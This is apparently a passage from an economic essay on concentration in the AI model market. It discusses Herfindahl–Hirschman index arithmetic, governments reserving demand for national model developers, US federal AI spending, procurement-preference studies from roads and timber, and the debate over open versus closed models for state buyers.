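A French ministry can choose among half a dozen certified companies if it insists on a European host, but it may find only Mistral if it insists on a European model. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share of sales. It runs from near 0, when many small firms share a market, to 10,000, when one firm has all of it. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a firm with 40% of sales adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

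### One purchase, two markets

Suppose that three developers hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's spending on AI models. The index is

40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here 2.9. Now suppose that governments reserve a tenth of the world's spending for one local firm, and the three developers split the rest in their old proportions. Their shares fall to 36%, 31.5% and 22.5%, and the index becomes

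36² + 31.5² + 22.5² + 10² ≈ 2,895

The world market looks less concentrated, but a ministry that must buy within the reserved tenth of the market has only one seller, so the concentration index there is 10,000. A bank outside the segment may gain from the policy because it can now buy from four firms, three of which the ministry can no longer use.

Whether reserving a tenth of spending raises or lowers the world index also depends on which firms can receive it. If the rule admits only the largest of the three developers, as an expensive security requirement might, that firm's share rises to 46% and the index to about 3,615.

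When the money goes to a newcomer, the arithmetic is

new index = (1 − s)² × H + 10,000 × s²

where H is the old index and s the reserved share of spending, written as a fraction. With H at 3,450, the index falls for any reserved share up to about 51%. Governments buy nothing like half of the world's AI, so the world index will fall almost every time a state shelters a newcomer, however weak its model or high its price. That makes the index a poor test of whether the policy is a good one.

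The index inside the protected segment mostly depends on how many firms the rule admits. When the Pentagon went from one frontier developer on its classified networks to three, the lowest possible index for that segment fell from 10,000 to 3,333.

### What the measurements show

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole language model market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The fall in concentration is believable, but the index values are less certain because the datasets Du describes record prices and training costs, not sales. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using the 2,500 threshold from the 2010 US merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for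 a highly concentrated market to 1,800, so the 2026 market would count as highly concentrated under them.

The index is higher for a narrower market. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, the connection that lets one program use another. Even with equal shares, these three would bring the index to about 2,580.

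OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that data on market shares are hard to get, and instead counts the developers that offer the best available quality at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and few models stay in the group for more than a few months. These findings are better evidence that leaders can lose their position than any single value of the index, although a developer can belong to the group and sell very little.

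The index also varies with what people use the models for. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to buy or train a language model, charts it for a dozen kinds of use. The chart comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Translation scored near 8,000, which is what a market split 89 to 11 between two firms would give. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The index for all uses together was much lower because different model developers led in different uses.

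OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its traffic at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Its shares are measured in tokens instead of money, so a million tokens of translation, at an average of $0.17, count as much as a million tokens of search-engine optimisation at $1.40. No classified network connects to the marketplace. Demirer and colleagues caution that their shares do not represent the global market.

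Lu and colleagues conclude from the chart that a national model is unlikely to displace commercial ones in the most concentrated uses, and that its developers should aim for work where public trust or local language matters more. The advice may be right, but the chart supports it only weakly. For translation, users choose cheap models of modest ability, which a small national laboratory can train. A high concentration index for translation may only mean that one cheap model happened to be popular that year.

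Ordinary companies also tend to rely on one model. In records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. So a ministry with one supplier is not unusual, but it may have to change a rule before it can switch models, which a firm can usually do the next month.

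### Living on protected customers

The index does not reveal whether a sheltered firm can pay its bills. Suppose that a model costs $2 billion a year to keep current, and that its developer has protected sales of $1 billion with a 50% margin over running costs. Those sales leave $500 million, a quarter of what the developer needs. To break even on the same customers, it would have to multiply its prices by

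(1 − m) + F / R = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5

where m is the margin, F the yearly cost of keeping the model current and R the protected sales at today's prices.

Even that assumes that customers keep using as much as before. A ministry with a fixed budget would have to cut its use in proportion to the price rise, so the developer's sales would stay at $1 billion and no price could raise the $2 billion.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid it at most $100 million a year. If Anthropic earned a 50% margin, the Pentagon would have had to pay more than 40 times that amount to cover the company's 2025 training costs by itself.

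A developer in this position can look for customers elsewhere, as Mistral and Cohere have done. In the example, it would need another $3 billion of sales at the same margin. Alternatively, the state could give it the missing $1.5 billion a year, or the developer could spend only $500 million on its model and accept a weaker one.

Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION models serve Southeast Asian languages that commercial models handle badly. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, describe how the team trained two small models from scratch, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and then switched to adapting other developers' open models, which took less training. Adapting one with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 chip-hours, a little over 1% of the roughly 6.4 million that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model of that size. The next version had only 27 billion parameters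 because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

Switzerland trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch on a public supercomputer, using about 6 million chip-hours. Neither country requires its government offices to use the national model for everything. A state can evidently fund a model as research without reserving customers for it, if it does not need that model to be at the frontier.

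Reserving customers can also reduce the number of suppliers in the open market. In the earlier illustration, $30 billion a year above running costs supported six firms at $5 billion each. Suppose governments reserve $3 billion of that for a local firm with no other customers. The remaining $27 billion supports five firms, and the local firm is $2 billion short of the $5 billion it needs. If the state makes up the difference, the world still has six suppliers, but only five of them compete for every customer. The index would rise slightly, from 1,667 to 1,720. The effect depends on how close the weakest firm was to failing, since a slightly larger market could still have supported six firms outside the reserved portion.

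### How much governments buy

The protected part of the market is small next to what the leading developers earn. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 for descriptions that mention artificial intelligence. They found 1,743 contracts, worth up to $91.8 billion if agencies order everything the contracts allow. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion.

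Spread evenly over the period, that is about $2.8 billion a year, roughly the amount Anthropic took in every two weeks during the third quarter of 2026. Ceilings are an especially poor guide to spending in this business, as the gap between Palantir's Army ceiling and its recorded orders showed.

A keyword search of contract descriptions picks up consulting contracts that mention AI only in passing and misses models that agencies buy as part of a cloud subscription. Deltek, which sells market research to contractors, found $5.6 billion of commitments over three fiscal years in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*. The earlier edition of the Brookings study found $675 million over 21 months of the same period. Most of the difference must come from what each counted as AI.

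The armed forces dominate both counts. Denford and colleagues attribute 98.9% of the potential value to the Defense Department and $138 million to the Department of Health and Human Services. The one-dollar offers probably explain some of that gap, since an agency that gives its whole staff an assistant for a dollar adds almost nothing to the total value.

Among suppliers, 87% hold only one or two of these contracts, and about a third of the contracts went to small businesses in purchases open only to them. A few large firms still hold much of the value, although Denford and colleagues see the number of small suppliers as a sign of health. The concentration index is based on shares of contract value, so a thousand firms with 0.01% each would add only 0.1 points to it.

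| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI contracts, potential value | $91.8 billion | Contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 |
| US federal AI contracts, money committed | $7.2 billion | The same contracts |
| Palantir's sales to governments | $2.4 billion | 2025 |
| Mistral's recurring revenue, all customers | $1 billion a year | Target for the end of 2026 |
| Cohere's recurring revenue, all customers | About $400 million a year | September 2026, middle estimate |
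| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | July to September 2026 |

Mistral and Cohere together would earn about $1.4 billion a year from all their customers, or 2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. By the rough guesses made earlier (3% of Mistral's revenue from the French state and $20 million a year from Cohere's public customers), their sales to governments total about $50 million a year, which is about what Anthropic took in every seven hours.

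Governments have helped these companies far more as shareholders. Canada's planned purchase of about $1.14 billion in Cohere shares is more than 20 times that yearly figure. Sovereign demand is also much larger for chips than for models, with Nvidia's sovereign sales reported at about $30 billion a year. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that rival designers had about a third of the AI chip market at the end of 2025. Nvidia's two-thirds alone would put the index for chips above 4,400. Much of the money that governments spend on variety in models therefore ends up in a more concentrated market.

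Gertz and Kilcrease count governments as one of four sources of income for AI developers, along with businesses, consumers and the developers' own use of their models. People in the industry told them they expect businesses to become the largest source. Based on current figures, government orders could determine whether Cohere survives a bad year, but not which company leads the industry.

### Lessons from roads, timber and weapons

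Governments favoured weaker bidders long before AI, and economists have worked out when this raises the price governments pay. Suppose that a foreign firm can do a job for 60 and a local firm for 100, and that each knows the other's cost. The foreign firm bids just under 100 and wins. If the government deducts 20% from the local bid before comparing the two, the foreign firm must bid just under 80 to win, so the government still buys from it but pays about 20 less. If the deduction is 50%, the local firm can win with a bid just under 120, because the government counts that bid as just under 60, which is less than the foreign firm's cost.

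In *Government Procurement and International Trade*, McAfee and McMillan (1989) analyzed the more realistic case in which bidders don't know each other's costs. They showed that a modest preference for higher-cost domestic firms can lower the price a government expects to pay, because it makes lower-cost firms bid more aggressively.

This result supports a mild sovereignty score like the one the European Commission used in its cloud tender. It supports outright exclusion much less, because a bidder that cannot win puts no pressure on the others. The result also assumes that the stronger firm has profit to give up. A preference could push down the price of a frontier model that sells well above its running cost, but it could hardly lower a one-dollar offer. A ministry choosing between Mistral and OpenAI is also comparing models of different quality, so a lower price may not be what it most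 needs.

Stronger firms can also stay away from contracts that favor their rivals. Marion (2007), in *Are Bid Preferences Benign?*, compared road-building contracts in California, where small firms received a 5% bid preference on projects funded only by the state but none on projects with federal money. The government paid 3.8% more where the preference applied, and Marion traced the increase to large, low-cost firms bidding less often.

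AI suppliers might be less easily deterred from bidding than road builders, because the largest have already paid for their security authorisations and one more bid costs them little. A developer that has not yet paid for authorisation might decide that a market with a preference against it is not worth entering. Road contracts are also easier to compare than AI contracts, because many builders offer nearly the same thing.

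*Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) studies US Forest Service timber sales, some of which were open only to small firms. The paper models how firms decide to enter and bid, checks the model against the restricted sales, and uses it to test other policies. Closing a sale to large firms substantially reduced revenue and efficiency. Letting all firms bid and subsidising the small ones would have raised revenue and small firms' profits with little loss of efficiency.

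That is a good argument for replacing bans with preferences when the aim is to help local industry. It applies poorly to security rules, because a ministry that fears a foreign cut-off is no safer with a cheaper foreign bid. Timber also differs from AI because the Forest Service sells each tract once, and a small logger can wait for the next sale without spending billions to stay in business. An AI developer that loses a contract may not be around to bid on the next one, so the buyer has an extra reason to support a second supplier, but doing so costs much more.

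The American arms industry became much more concentrated even though security and nationality rules sheltered it from foreign rivals. The U.S. Defense Department's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors has fallen from 51 to five since the early 1990s. If firms had equal shares, that would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 196 to 2,000. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and in 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives at a dinner that many of their companies would not survive. The department then helped to pay the costs of mergers. In 1998, however, the government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

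AI differs from the arms industry because demand is growing quickly and most customers are private. When the Pentagon bought less, arms makers with no other buyer had to merge or leave the market, whereas Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. A new AI model can also challenge the old one within months, while a new fighter programme may come once in 20 years. The comparison fits much better for an AI supplier that depends on one state's orders. Its costs rise with each generation of models, it has nowhere else to sell, and the ministry may prefer a merger to a bankruptcy. Germany's main contender, Aleph Alpha, has already agreed to join Cohere.

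### Who gains in the long run

People who favour sheltering suppliers argue that protected orders keep challengers in business until they can compete. The best example is Palantir, which grew through intelligence and military work and now earns nearly half its revenue from businesses. But Palantir had to sue to get its big opportunity with the Army, so open competition helped it as much as shelter did. Among model developers, Mistral and Cohere have survived mainly on private customers and investors. Public orders may have reassured those customers and investors, but nobody can measure by how much.

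Lu and colleagues make a more modest case for early support. They argue that a country that trains no AI models falls steadily further behind in skills, because people learn this work by doing it. Small training projects and national quality tests keep open the option of building more later, at a fraction of the cost of a protected market.

Others expect protected demand to favour the few firms that already have clearances. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this applies to cloud companies but not to model developers. A cloud company's customers store huge amounts of data with it, build their other systems around it and rely on security authorisations that took years to obtain. Model developers lack this protection because anyone with the weights can copy a model in minutes.

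The record since then supports much of this. Three of the eight companies the Pentagon admitted to its secret networks in May mainly provide clouds, and Palantir's platform outlasted the model inside it. The OECD adds that security fears could lead customers to buy AI and cybersecurity tools as one package, which would favour large companies that sell both. It cites a 74% share of the world market for the three biggest cloud providers in 2023. On that figure, those three alone put the index for clouds at 1,825 or more. Yet the Pentagon's faster approvals show that a government can choose to weaken this protection.

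A government might also find that it can't let a supplier fail. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a company with a monopoly at any level of the AI industry could become "too big to fail" and resist rules it disliked. They are describing a developer that pulls far ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its models improve themselves, rather than a supplier with a protected contract. They also see some security advantages in a monopoly, because a single company could more easily keep dangerous models from terrorists or hostile states. They think it more likely that a few firms will share the market behind high barriers to entry, with none of them secure in its position.

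Protected demand could produce a smaller version of the "too big to fail" problem. If Cohere ran out of money, Canada and Germany, as shareholders, might feel obliged to rescue it. But Cohere could hardly dictate policy to either country, because its customers can find other models. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude in early 2026 was more serious, since its forces were using the model in a war. Even so, Anthropic won no concession on its contract terms. The dependence kept Claude in use for some months, but it gave Anthropic less power than "too big to fail" suggests.

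Grogan thinks closed developers will lose the government market altogether. In Grogan's view, training costs no longer keep rivals out because open-weight models have caught up. A state that holds the weights can run a model on its own terms, and it keeps the model even if the supplier changes its rules, withdraws the product or goes bankrupt. The state also decides who may sell for secret work, so a developer cannot win it over with a better product. A ministry would then pay for chips, data and integration, and closed developers would have nothing left to offer.

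Open weights make hosting competitive. Demirer and colleagues found that at least ten companies offered to host each of 14 open models, while most closed models had a single host. A state that accepts any good open model can therefore have hosts compete on location and price, even if no local firm trains models.

Grogan's case against the closed developers is weaker. It relies heavily on DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million. Lu and colleagues note that such figures often cover only the final training run, and that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as that run. Adjusting for this would raise the cost to at most about $22 million, which is still very low but leaves out staff and failed projects. The best open models also still trail the best closed ones, especially in hacking.

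Customers also still pay for closed models, which handled roughly three-quarters of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025 even though open models with the same measured ability cost about 90% less. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year and its operating loss was about 3% of revenue, although Grogan had written in March that the economics of companies like Anthropic had already broken down.

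Grogan also writes that a customer can replace an API in an afternoon, but the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude from Maven. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's own National Security Agency adopted Anthropic's Mythos model, although it could have chosen any open-weight model.
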